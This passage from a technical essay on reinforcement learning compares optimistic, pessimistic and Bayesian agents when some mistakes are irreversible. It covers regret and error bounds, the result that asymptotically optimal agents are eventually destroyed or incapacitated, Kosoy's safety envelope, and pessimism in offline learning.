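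Even with resets, an optimistic agent can sacrifice too much reward for information. In another example from the same paper, the agent starts in front of many doors. One gives the full reward H, some lead to the cemetery, and others lead along a safe path that gives nearly as much as H. At the end of that path, the agent can test the same doors with only the last step's reward at stake. A fatal test at the start loses H, whereas taking the safe path and testing there loses at most 2. The optimistic agent never chooses the safe path deliberately, because any untried door might give H, while the path gives at most H − 1.

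In the example with the 1% risk, resets also show how optimism differs from trusting the observed frequency. Suppose a company replaces each wrecked robot with a new one that inherits all the records. If the first accident comes on the 100th use, the observed frequency is 1%, and a robot that goes by it switches to the safe action. An optimistic robot instead goes by the lowest risk that is still plausible at the 95% level, which is about 0.05%. This is below the 0.1% at which the two actions are equally good, so the second robot also takes the risky action. If an accident wrecks it on its own 100th use, the lowest plausible risk rises to about 0.18%, and the third robot takes the safe action.

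In this example, the company loses two robots to learn about one action, which may be acceptable if robots are cheap. But if a robot injures someone, replacing it doesn't undo the injury. The regret calculation counts only the rewards the agent misses, so it leaves out that harm unless the designer has included it in the rewards.

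## What do guarantees promise when some mistakes are permanent?

UCRL2's guarantee doesn't cover environments with traps because it assumes a finite diameter. Other theorems about optimistic agents allow traps, and Sunehag and Hutter proved some of the most general ones. Their environments need not be Markov decision processes. The next observation and reward can depend on everything the agent has done and seen. The agent may therefore never be in the same situation twice and can't count what followed each state, so it uses a set of hypotheses, each of which predicts what will follow any history.

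### Accepting both sides of a bet

Sunehag and Hutter first ask whether an optimistic agent can be rational. Decision theorists often define rationality by the bets an agent accepts. The classical conditions are:

- for every bet, the agent is willing to accept it, to reject it, or to do either;
- it is willing to accept a bet exactly when it is willing to reject the opposite bet, in which gains and losses change places;
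- if it accepts two bets, it also accepts them combined, in any positive amounts;
- it always accepts a bet that wins whatever happens.

An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it had a single probability for each outcome. It accepts a bet if the expected gain is positive and rejects it if the expected gain is negative.

The rational optimist satisfies a weaker form of the second condition: if it rejects a bet, it must accept the opposite one, but it may also accept both. The remaining conditions apply to rejection, so the agent rejects sure losses and any combination of bets that it rejects separately. Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent acts as if it had a set of probability distributions and accepted a bet if the expected gain was positive under at least one of them.

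Suppose the agent's set contains two probabilities of rain tomorrow, 30% and 60%. One bet wins 0.9 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't. At 60%, the expected gain is 0.14, so the agent accepts. Another bet loses 1 if it rains and wins 0.9 if it doesn't. At 30%, the expected gain is 0.33, so the agent accepts this too. An agent that holds both bets loses 0.1 whether or not it rains. It would reject the two bets if they were offered together, but a bookmaker could get it to accept them one at a time.

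Sunehag and Hutter reply that a learning agent doesn't accept several bets at once, and that it may have to accept a bet to see its outcome. The second point applies to the farmer's new seed but not to rain, which the agent can see without betting.

They still consider the classical conditions right for an agent that can plan its whole life, because such a plan already includes the value of anything it might learn. Real agents plan less far ahead. A program that will play a thousand games of Pac-Man may plan only to the end of the current one. If it maximises its expected score in that game, it ignores how much an experiment could help it in later games.

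### What optimism adds to a Bayesian agent

AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, mixes all computable environments into one prior, with more weight on simpler ones, and follows the policy with the highest expected reward. Optimistic AIXI has several priors, and at each step it finds the best policy under each prior and acts on the one with the highest predicted value.

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the difference with six states in a line. The agent starts at the left end, where the reward is 0, and can move left or right. Each of the four states in the middle gives −1. The state at the right end gives +1 at every step in one possible world and −1 in the other. With γ = 0.9, the values at the start are:

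| Reward at the right end | Stay at the left end | Walk to the right end, and return if it gives −1 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 3.12 |
| −1 | 0 | −6.13 |
| Even odds | 0 | −1.50 |

A Bayesian agent that gives the two worlds equal weight never moves. It gets no evidence by staying, so its beliefs never change, and in the good world it misses a reward of 1 per step forever. An optimistic agent might instead have two priors, one with 90% on the good world and one with 90% on the bad. Under the first prior, the walk is worth 2.20, so the agent goes. If the right end gives −1, the agent updates both priors to put all their weight on the bad world and walks back, having lost 9 units of reward before discounting.

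If the two worlds are equally likely, the walk loses 1.50 on average, so the Bayesian agent is right to stay. The optimist gains a guarantee that holds in both worlds, but does worse than the Bayesian agent in the bad one. With a discount factor above about 0.93, the Bayesian agent would make the walk too.

The corresponding theorem for AIXI requires that the prior give every possible course of events at least some fixed fraction of its true probability, and that the value expected under it be at least the true optimum from some time on. AIXI's value then converges to the best possible from its current history. The equal-weight agent fails the second condition in the good world, because it expects a value of 0 when 3.12 is available. With several priors, it is enough for at least one to be optimistic at any given time, and it need not always be the same one.

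The proof resembles the basic argument for optimism. The agent's predictions converge to the truth along the path it actually follows, so the gap between the value it predicts and the value it gets shrinks to zero. Since the predicted value is at least the optimum, the value it gets can't stay below the optimum by any fixed amount.

A designer can also make a single prior optimistic by adding an invented world. Suppose the prior puts 1% on a world where the right end gives 100 per step, and divides the rest equally between the other two worlds. The walk is now worth about 5, so the Bayesian agent takes it.

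### A limit on the number of errors

The strongest guarantee is for the simplest optimistic agent, which starts with a finite list of deterministic environments that must include the true one. The agent acts as if the most promising one is real until an observation contradicts it, then chooses again from those that remain.

The agent never drops the true environment from its finite list, so the contradictions must end. From then on, the agent receives exactly the rewards that its current hypothesis predicts. Those rewards are at least as much as the true environment can give, so the agent is acting optimally. The hypothesis can still be wrong, but only about things the agent never does.

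To count the errors, call a step poor if the agent's value is more than ε below the best possible from its current history. Suppose the current hypothesis will predict the next ℓ steps correctly. The agent then gets the promised rewards for those steps, and everything later is worth at most γ^ℓ/(1 − γ). If ℓ is large enough to bring this down to ε, the present step isn't poor. Poor steps therefore occur only within ℓ steps before a contradiction. With N environments there are at most N − 1 contradictions, which gives

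number of poor steps ≤ (N − 1) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

For 10 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 9 × 4.605/0.1, or about 414 steps. Each contradiction accounts for at most about 46 of them.

The bound grows in proportion to the length of the list, which is unavoidable in general but makes the bound unworkable for long lists. A panel of 20 lights, each permanently on or off, has more than a million possible configurations, and the bound is about 48 million steps. Sunehag and Hutter reduce it by building environments from laws, such as "light 3 is always off". Forty laws, two per light, cover all the configurations, and a single look at light 3 rules out half of the configurations. Their bound for laws is about 1,800 steps.

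If outcomes are random, one observation can't contradict a hypothesis. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* left error bounds for this case to future work, and *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) provided one. Its algorithm, MERL, drops an environment when the rewards collected over many trials differ too much from what that environment predicts. For N environments, the paper proves upper and lower bounds on the number of poor steps, both of order N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) up to logarithmic factors. The constants in the upper bound are very large. For ten environments with the same γ and ε, and a 5% chance of failure, it is about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps.

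When MERL explores, it chooses the policy whose value varies most across the remaining environments, rather than choosing optimistically. Sunehag and Hutter consider such pure exploration irrational even by their weaker conditions. It can lead an agent to choose an option worth between 0 and 0.3 over one worth between 0.7 and 0.8, even though the second is always better. They keep MERL's test for dropping environments but choose actions optimistically.

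### What the count leaves out

None of these theorems needs to assume that the agent can undo its mistakes, because they compare the agent with the best continuation of its history so far. When the optimist enters the bad room, it makes one error. Inside the room, the best continuation is worth 0 and so is the agent's, so no later step counts as an error, and the agent has made only one of the 414 errors allowed in the example.

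An agent can destroy itself and still do well if only its errors are counted. Suppose one agent switches itself off permanently on its first step, while another makes 300 poor steps as it learns and then earns the maximum forever. The first has made one error and the second 300, so the first ranks higher. Sunehag and Hutter give self-destruction as a reason not to aim only for the fewest errors. Their error bounds are directly meaningful if the best achievable value is the same after every possible history. Otherwise, they want the bounds combined with a requirement that the agent choose rationally. They acknowledge that even this doesn't prevent disaster, and write that there are "no agents that can guarantee good outcomes" in general reinforcement learning.

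The same gap exists in ordinary Markov decision processes. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, point out that sample complexity does not limit when the agent acts poorly or how poorly it acts. It counts a step that loses slightly more than ε the same as one that loses everything.

Strehl and colleagues' bound for R-MAX is of order S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), ignoring logarithms. For the robot mower, with three states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 18 billion steps whether the ditch is shallow or too steep to climb. They prefer bounds that don't depend on the diameter because it may be hard to know in advance. But since the bound is the same for both ditches, the designer can't use it to tell whether the mower could get stuck.

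Regret counts the reward an agent loses by falling into a trap, so theorists have to exclude traps before they can prove that regret grows more slowly than time. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) excludes them by assuming that the best long-run average reward is the same from every state, and does not mention the diameter.

One can also remove the trap from the comparison less visibly. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, present an optimistic form of Q-learning that they prove can "operate with some level of competence in any environment". They compare its reward with that of policies whose average settles down at a known rate. If a policy's long-run average is λ, its averaging time is the smallest τ such that, from every history and for every T,

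|average reward over the next T steps − λ| ≤ τ/T

The policy of always taking the safe action outside the bad door has a long-run average of 0.5. If the agent is already in the room, however, the policy's average is 0 for every T, and the difference of 0.5 exceeds τ/T once T is larger than 2τ. The policy therefore has no finite averaging time τ, so the guarantee doesn't compare the agent with it. Any policy that does have a finite averaging time must have a long-run average of 0 here, because that is what it earns in the room. An agent that enters the room at once therefore meets the standard.

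The standard is much more informative when the effects of mistakes fade. Dong and colleagues simulate a service station where new customers come less often if any of the last twelve had a long wait. Their agent learns that fast service brings more business. It loses some customers by serving slowly at first, but it can restore its reputation by serving the next twelve quickly.

### Agents that are optimal in the limit

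Asymptotic optimality has the same gap, since the mower in the steep ditch counts as optimal from its second step on. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter say the problem seems unavoidable for learners in environments with traps.

The standard is still hard to meet in every computable environment. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent, whose value must converge to the optimum, has to stop making long runs of "down" at some point. But in a second world, identical up to that point, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes that run, so it never discovers the reward. Lattimore and Hutter use this argument to prove that, for any computable discounting, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

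They also prove that a computable deterministic policy can't achieve even the weak form, which requires optimal value only on average over time. For any such policy, there is a computable world that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent deviates from the policy and 0 otherwise, so an agent that follows the policy earns nothing.

An agent that explores at random can avoid the first argument, because there is no fixed date after which it has stopped making long runs. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces one called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn about which environment it is in. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if how far ahead it effectively looks has a fixed limit, as it does with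 a constant discount factor.

### Why such agents are destroyed or incapacitated

The same three researchers later proved what this achievement leads to. Their theorem uses two definitions and an assumption:

- An event is *accessible infinitely often* if there is a computable plan and a recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring, such that following the plan from that situation for a fixed number of steps causes the event with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise, the event *becomes inaccessible*.
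- The *No Heaven* assumption is that no sequence of actions has a value approaching the maximum, which is the value of receiving the highest reward forever. The agent may still receive the highest reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't do so nearly all the time.

Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. One such event is the agent's destruction, so an agent that is never destroyed must eventually lose any recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer harm itself, which a person can do with just a pen.

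To see why, imagine a lever that the agent can pull at any time. Each pull has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrecking the agent and otherwise does nothing. Suppose the agent pulls it seven times and then never again. Another computable world is identical except that the eighth pull brings the highest reward forever. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world, it could reach the maximum value at any time by pulling the lever, but by the No Heaven assumption, its actual value stays below the maximum by some margin. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the premise.

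The same argument works for any number in place of seven, so the agent must pull the lever infinitely often. Its chance of surviving n pulls is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 pulls, about 0.005% after 10,000, and zero in the limit. The same reasoning applies to any computable plan and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never jumped, so he never ruled it out, but a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to try.

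For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker. Every event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, meaning that opportunities to cause it no longer take up a positive fraction of the agent's time. An agent that can reach the lever on every hundredth step will eventually wreck itself, but the weak version doesn't require an agent to keep pulling the lever if it can reach it only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

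The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed. If the agent pulled the lever only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it would have an even chance of surviving until about step 10²⁰⁸. In small worlds with many traps, destruction can happen much sooner. Cohen and colleagues simulated a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that gives a reward of −30 forever. They ran approximate versions of Inq and two weakly asymptotically optimal agents, BayesExp and a form of Thompson sampling, and reported that all three explored until they fell into traps.

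The second outcome, being "incapacitated", need not be bad, since a designer might want the lever permanently out of the agent's reach. But the theorem covers every event, including an injury to a bystander, so the designer would have to make each harmful event inaccessible before the agent caused it.

### What would it cost to reject an assumption?

Without the No Heaven assumption, the agent might find a way to get nearly the highest reward forever, and could then stop exploring. Designers could arrange this by promising the agent maximum reward and making sure it recognises the promise. Cohen and colleagues note that this basically freezes the agent's policy. The designers could no longer use rewards to correct it. The promise also wouldn't protect Inq, BayesExp or the Thompson sampling agent, which keep trying everything whether or not such lasting reward is available.

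A designer can also require good performance only in a limited set of environments. The proof depends on the world in which the eighth pull brings heaven, and the designer can leave that world out. The theorem doesn't apply to Sunehag and Hutter's agent because it has only ten hypotheses and stops experimenting after at most nine contradictions. But its guarantee holds only if the true environment is one of the ten. Otherwise, the observations may contradict all ten hypotheses and leave the agent with none to act on.

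A longer list makes this less likely but can also make the agent more reckless. Suppose the designer adds 100 worlds, one where heaven follows the first pull, one where it follows the second, and so on up to the hundredth. Until the agent has ruled them all out, at least one offers more reward than the ordinary world, so the optimist pulls the lever 100 times. If each pull had a 1% chance of wrecking the agent, it would have a 37% chance of surviving all 100.

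The conclusion doesn't apply to agents that aren't asymptotically optimal, such as AIXI, which may stop exploring once it judges that another trial isn't worth the risk or the reward it would give up. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the switch never happens. With γ = 0.9, and values scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, trying the second action on the first step raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed try at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the action will ever give a reward at only about 1%. Trying it again then has an expected value of at most 0.46, less than the 0.5 from always taking the first action, so the agent never does.

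If the action does start to give reward later, the agent loses 1/2 per step forever. The agent believes this has about a 1% chance of happening. In exchange, it can leave the lever alone. Cohen and his co-authors consider this behaviour reasonable given their theorem, and propose the more modest aim of doing at least as well in the limit as a mentor who chooses the exploratory actions.

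## Do pessimistic or Bayesian agents do better when mistakes may be permanent?

AIXI can leave a dangerous lever alone because it weighs the possible gain against the risk. Other agents are cautious by design. The two kinds can act differently when the safe action earns 0.5 per step and the untried door leads to a room that earns either 1 or 0 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayesian agent that gives the good room a probability of q values entering at 10q and staying at 5, so it enters only if q is above one half. A worst-case agent compares the lowest possible values, 0 for entering and 5 for staying, and never enters. If the door led to the good room, the worst-case agent gives up 0.5 per step forever.

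The worst-case agent is as insensitive to the stakes as the optimist. If the safe action gave a reward of only 0.01, the Bayesian would enter whenever q was above 1%, but the worst-case agent would still stay outside.

Now add a window. Looking through it takes one step without reward and shows which room lies behind the door. For the Bayesian, looking first is worth

0.9 × [10q + 5(1 − q)] = 4.5 + 4.5q

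Looking first is better than both entering blindly and staying for any q between about 11% and 82%. The optimist doesn't look because it assumes the room is good, and looking would then only delay the reward, lowering its value from 10 to 9. The worst-case agent doesn't look either because it assumes the room is bad, and looking would then lower the value of staying from 5 to 4.5. Only the Bayesian values the information, because it considers both possibilities.

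### Why not simply be Bayesian?

A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest expected reward over all the worlds it considers possible, including the value of anything it might learn on the way. This is the natural standard when some mistakes are permanent, because it accounts for both how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is. But those probabilities depend on a prior chosen by the designer. Sunehag and Hutter point out that the policy is optimal by definition under that prior but may do much worse in the true environment. If the agent believes that 90% of doors are good when only 10% are, it goes through the door and earns 0.1 per step on average instead of the 0.5 it would earn by staying out, and it can discover the error in its prior only by going through.

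Computation is the other obstacle. With a discount factor of 0.99999, an agent has to look about 100,000 steps ahead, and Sunehag and Hutter note that simulating that far at every step is completely infeasible. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, points out more generally that finding the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses. So no method can do it quickly for every large problem, unless all problems whose solutions are quick to check are also quick to solve.

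Kosoy also considers whether an agent could overcome the difficulty by learning. A prior is learnable if some algorithm's average regret per step under it goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient. Priors that include traps usually aren't learnable. If the door has no window and the odds are even, every agent loses 0.25 per step on average, however patient it is. With the window, the loss is about one step's reward in total, so the prior is learnable. Even checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard.

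### Optimism where a doubt is cheap to resolve

Kosoy therefore looks for kinds of priors that a computer can check efficiently, and proposes one called the "expanding safety envelope". Each hypothesis about the world comes with a list of safe actions for every state. An action is safe if taking it doesn't lower the best long-run average reward still available. Each list must also contain at least one action that is optimal for a very patient agent. The agent then proceeds as follows:

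1. It takes random actions from among those that are safe under every hypothesis it still holds.
2. Eventually it settles into a set of states that it keeps visiting, and it learns what the permitted actions do there.
3. It discards the hypotheses that these observations contradict.
4. With fewer hypotheses left, more actions may be safe under all of them, so the agent adds these and starts again.

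Suppose the hall with the door also leads to an office, where a plan of the building shows what is behind the door. Under every hypothesis, the agent can walk to the office and back. The door is forbidden at first because the room is bad under one hypothesis. The agent wanders between the hall and the office and sees the plan. If the plan shows a good room, the door is safe under all the remaining hypotheses, and the agent may enter. Without a plan, the door stays forbidden even if the room is good.

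The procedure fails if the agent reaches a state where no action is safe under all its hypotheses. Kosoy argues that a computer can efficiently check in advance whether this will happen. She left open what regret bounds the method can achieve and how to find the most probable set of hypotheses on which it works. The designer also has to supply the lists of safe actions, and a wrong entry could send the agent into a trap.

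The principle behind the method is to be optimistic about doubts that the agent can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about doubts that it can resolve only with a large loss. Kosoy suggests that this may be a good enough approximation to Bayes-optimal behavior, but doesn't claim that it is Bayes-optimal. She would also apply it to mistakes that the agent can undo only with a large loss. The usual regret bounds depend on the diameter or a similar quantity, so the worst possible mistake determines the bound, even if a sensible agent would never make it.

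### Ruling out disasters first

Sunehag and Hutter suggest a simpler combination. The agent first excludes every action that would lead to disaster in at least one of the environments it considers possible, then chooses optimistically among the rest. The farmer from the first section would still try a new wheat that might yield 2 or 7 tonnes, but not one that might leave a fungus in the soil. Sunehag and Hutter's error bounds then apply to the remaining actions. The exclusion may lower the best achievable reward, because it may remove the best action.

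In the heaven and hell example, this rule excludes both actions, since each leads to hell in one of the two worlds. Sunehag and Hutter say that the agent would then have to consider both again. Pessimism can also fail to separate the options in less extreme problems. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies how to choose among a language model's candidate responses when several reward functions fit the data. A pessimist scores each response by its lowest reward under any of these functions. In one of the paper's examples, both candidates score 0, so the pessimist cannot pick out the good one.

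A pessimistic agent is likely to exclude more actions when its list of hypotheses is longer, since a single hypothesis can exclude an action. If the designer adds a hypothesis for each action under which it is fatal, the agent will exclude every action. A pessimistic agent therefore needs some way to ignore far-fetched dangers.

### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent whose pessimism depends on a single number, β. The agent assigns a probability to each model of the world and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models in order, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to more than β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. It leaves some decisions to a mentor, with a probability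 that falls to zero over time.

At the door, leaving the mentor aside, a 95% pessimistic agent ignores the bad room only if the good one has a probability above 95%. The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Enters if the safe action pays 0.5 and the good room is | Enters if the safe action pays 0.01 and the good room is |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | plausible at all | plausible at all |
| Bayesian | more than 50% probable | more than 1% probable |
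| 95% pessimist | more than 95% probable | more than 95% probable |
| Worst-case agent | certain | certain |

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely ever to cause a given event for the first time, even if its designer never described or thought of the event. The proof reverses the lever argument, in which an agent had to keep pulling because the next pull would bring heaven in some possible world. For any event E, the pessimistic agent's models include one that matches the true world until E first happens and gives no reward from then on.

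Until E happens, the two worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the twin less probable relative to the true world. As long as the agent considers the twin, an action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then prefers any action with a higher worst-case value, and if there is none, it defers to the mentor.

The twin could still drop out if its probability fell too low. The chance that misleading observations ever push the true world's probability below a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%, and the twin's probability falls in proportion. This gives

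chance that the agent itself causes E for the first time ≤ (1 − β) / (prior probability of the twin)

If the twin starts with a probability of one in a million, β has to be 0.99999999 to keep the risk to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true world becomes probable before the agent takes over. If the true world's probability reaches 90% and the twin is a thousandth as probable, a β of about 0.99999 is enough.

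The guarantee covers one event at a time. An event that takes a complicated rule to recognise usually has a less probable twin, so it requires a higher β. The protection ends once the event has happened and rewards have continued, because the twin predicted that they would stop. The theorem also covers beneficial events, so the agent is equally reluctant to be the first to cure a disease.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent still does at least as well as its mentor in the limit. They present the agent as an ideal, since nobody can compute its policy unless the set of models is very simple. They also mention experiments from 2003 in which training for the worst possible return, an extreme form of pessimism, did more harm than good.

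### What does caution cost in an experiment?

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy helped develop, combines averaging with worst-case reasoning. An infra-Bayesian agent uses probabilities where it has grounds for them and assumes the worst where it has none. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small version of this agent and tested it on a bandit with a dangerous arm.

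One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that pays 1 more often also occasionally gives −1,000, which never happens in a safe world. The reported regrets correspond to a 1% chance of that loss per pull in runs of 100 pulls. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such probability and plans for the worse of the two kinds of world, but it assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm pays 1 more often.

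| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. The agent with the wrong prior kept pulling the dangerous arm until the first catastrophe, and more than a third of its runs had no catastrophe. Exploring by Thompson sampling barely helped, with catastrophes in 64.5% of runs.

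When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about 100 times the Bayesian's, because it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It avoided every catastrophe, but the Bayesian's catastrophe rate of 1.5% amounts to an average loss of about 15 per run, which is less than 39.6.

These results come from extreme cases. In a safe world, the higher-reward arm gives 0.4 more per pull on average, and in a risky one it gives 9.6 less. That arm is therefore the right choice if fewer than 4% of worlds are risky. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm this is can choose correctly with an inaccurate prior, as long as the probability it gives to a risky world is on the correct side of 4%. The worst-case approach is most useful when the designer can't tell which side of 4% is correct.

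The experiment also tests large losses rather than traps, because the agent can switch to the other arm after a catastrophe. Aryal and colleagues' program handles only problems in which the state never changes, so it can't yet represent a trap such as a room the agent can't leave.

### Learning from a fixed set of data

Researchers have studied pessimism most thoroughly in offline learning, where an agent must choose a policy from existing records, such as patients' files, without trying any actions itself. The agent therefore can't correct an optimistic estimate by testing it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls optimism counterproductive in this setting because it leads to policies that confidently choose actions with little support in the data.

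Even an agent that simply picks the treatment with the highest average result can choose badly. Suppose the records contain 900 trials of a treatment with a true benefit of 0.5 and one trial each of 20 others with no benefit, and each result has random noise with variance 1. The best of the 20 single results will be about 1.9 on average. In more than 99.9% of such datasets, at least one useless treatment has a higher average than the good one, so the agent picks a useless treatment.

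Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this a spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, because the same chance errors determine both the estimates and the choice. They correct for it by subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate instead of adding one. If the allowance is 3/√n after n trials, the good treatment scores about 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and a useless treatment tried once needs a result above 3.4 to beat it. The pessimist picks the good treatment in about 99% of datasets.

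This works because the allowance for the best option limits the pessimist's loss. Call this allowance b, and suppose every estimate is within its allowance of the truth. The pessimist's choice has a true value at least as high as its score, which is at least the best option's score, which is at least the best option's true value minus 2b. The loss is therefore at most 2b, or 0.2 in the example, however few trials the other options have. If the best option has few trials, the same calculation limits the loss relative to any good option that has many. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this as the main advantage of pessimism, which needs good data on only one good policy instead of on all policies.

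For Markov decision processes, Jin and colleagues use the same backward calculation as UCBVI but subtract the bonus instead of adding it. The loss is then at most twice the sum of the allowances along the optimal policy's path. They prove that, when the transition probabilities are linear in known features, no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than factors that depend on the number of features and the length of an episode. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to Q-learning, which needs no model.

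### Is pessimism always the best use of old data?

The case for pessimism is weaker than these theorems suggest. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) compare rules that score each option in a bandit by its average reward plus α/√n, where n is the number of times the option was tried. A rule is optimistic if α is positive, pessimistic if α is negative, and uses the averages alone if α is 0. They prove that, for a wide range of α, all these rules have the best possible worst-case loss up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, the best option has very few trials, so no rule can do well.

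Pessimism does much better on datasets that cover a good option well and the bad ones poorly, while optimism does much better when the data cover all the bad options well and the good ones hardly at all, because the uncertain options are then the good ones. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can come close to the best possible result on every problem, since any rule that does very well on one does far worse than necessary on another. In ordinary bandits, by contrast, KL-UCB can match the Lai–Robbins bound on every problem.

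They still see a reason to prefer pessimism, since optimism needs a less common kind of data. If five of ten options, chosen at random, have plentiful data, the pessimist's loss bound is lower than the optimist's at least 99.6% of the time. With two options, one of which has plentiful data, this figure drops to 50%. Pessimism is also nearly optimal if one measures its loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the best option's value. But a method can be nearly optimal by this measure and still have large losses when the best option has little data, which is when pessimism does badly.

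The answer also depends on how long the agent will act. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvári, 2025) studies an agent that starts with old data and then collects its own. With only one round left, an optimist will choose an option nobody has tried, even though it can no longer use what it learns. Over many rounds, the pessimist loses more. With ten options and at least 100 old trials of each, the pessimist's worst-case regret after 100,000 rounds is of order 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the optimist, ignoring constants and logarithms.

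Their algorithm switches between the two, taking the optimist's choice when its budget is positive and the pessimist's otherwise. The budget depends on how much reward the algorithm is sure to have earned and how much it could still make up by playing safe in the remaining rounds. Its regret is close to that of the better of the two, whether measured against the best option or against the policy that produced the data. Such a budget limits gradual losses, but it would not protect an agent from the bad door, because that loss continues after the agent stops exploring.

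Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) argue for a Bayesian alternative to pessimism in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. In their simplest example, the data cover only one of two arms, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always stays with that arm. Once deployed, the Bayesian agent briefly tries the other arm and then keeps whichever is better. It loses a little reward if the other arm is worse and gains a lot if that arm is better.

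For larger tasks they built NEUBAY, which trains a policy on simulated runs from 100 learned models. They compared it with other methods on 33 datasets from simulated robots:

| Kind of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY set new records on seven datasets, but its average score was below the best pessimistic method's in each of the four task groups. Adding a strong penalty for uncertainty lowered its average on one group from 80.1 to 57.4, but a penalty raised its score on one dataset in that group from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY also guards against uncertainty by ending a simulated run when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also avoids pessimism,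 on the grounds that it may stop a policy from generalising beyond the data.

These results don't apply to the door problem. Ni and colleagues' Bayesian agent does well in the bandit because it loses only a few rewards by trying the unknown arm, whereas an agent that tries a bad door loses everything. When actions are irreversible, a Bayesian agent has to include that loss in its calculation, and the quality of its decision again depends on the quality of its prior.

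### How pessimism confirms itself

An optimistic agent usually discovers that it has overestimated an action by trying it, but a pessimistic agent that wrongly rejects an action never collects the evidence that would correct it. For example, a pessimistic farmer whose old wheat yields 5 tonnes won't plant a new wheat whose lowest plausible yield is 2. Even if the new wheat would yield 6.5, the farmer never finds out.

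Sentenac and colleagues use this effect to prove that a pessimistic agent's regret can grow in proportion to time. In their example, the best option has the fewest earlier trials, and all the others always give the same reward. If the best option looks worse at the start, the agent chooses another. Because that option's reward never varies, the agent never lowers its estimate of it and never returns to the best one.

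Aryal and colleagues' agent behaves the same way in a second experiment. One arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change at every step. The agent always takes the second arm, because its lowest possible probability is higher. It would do so even if the first arm had long averaged 0.7 and the second 0.4. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive in order to exploit a switch. But if there is no adversary, the agent in that case needlessly loses an average of 0.3 per step.

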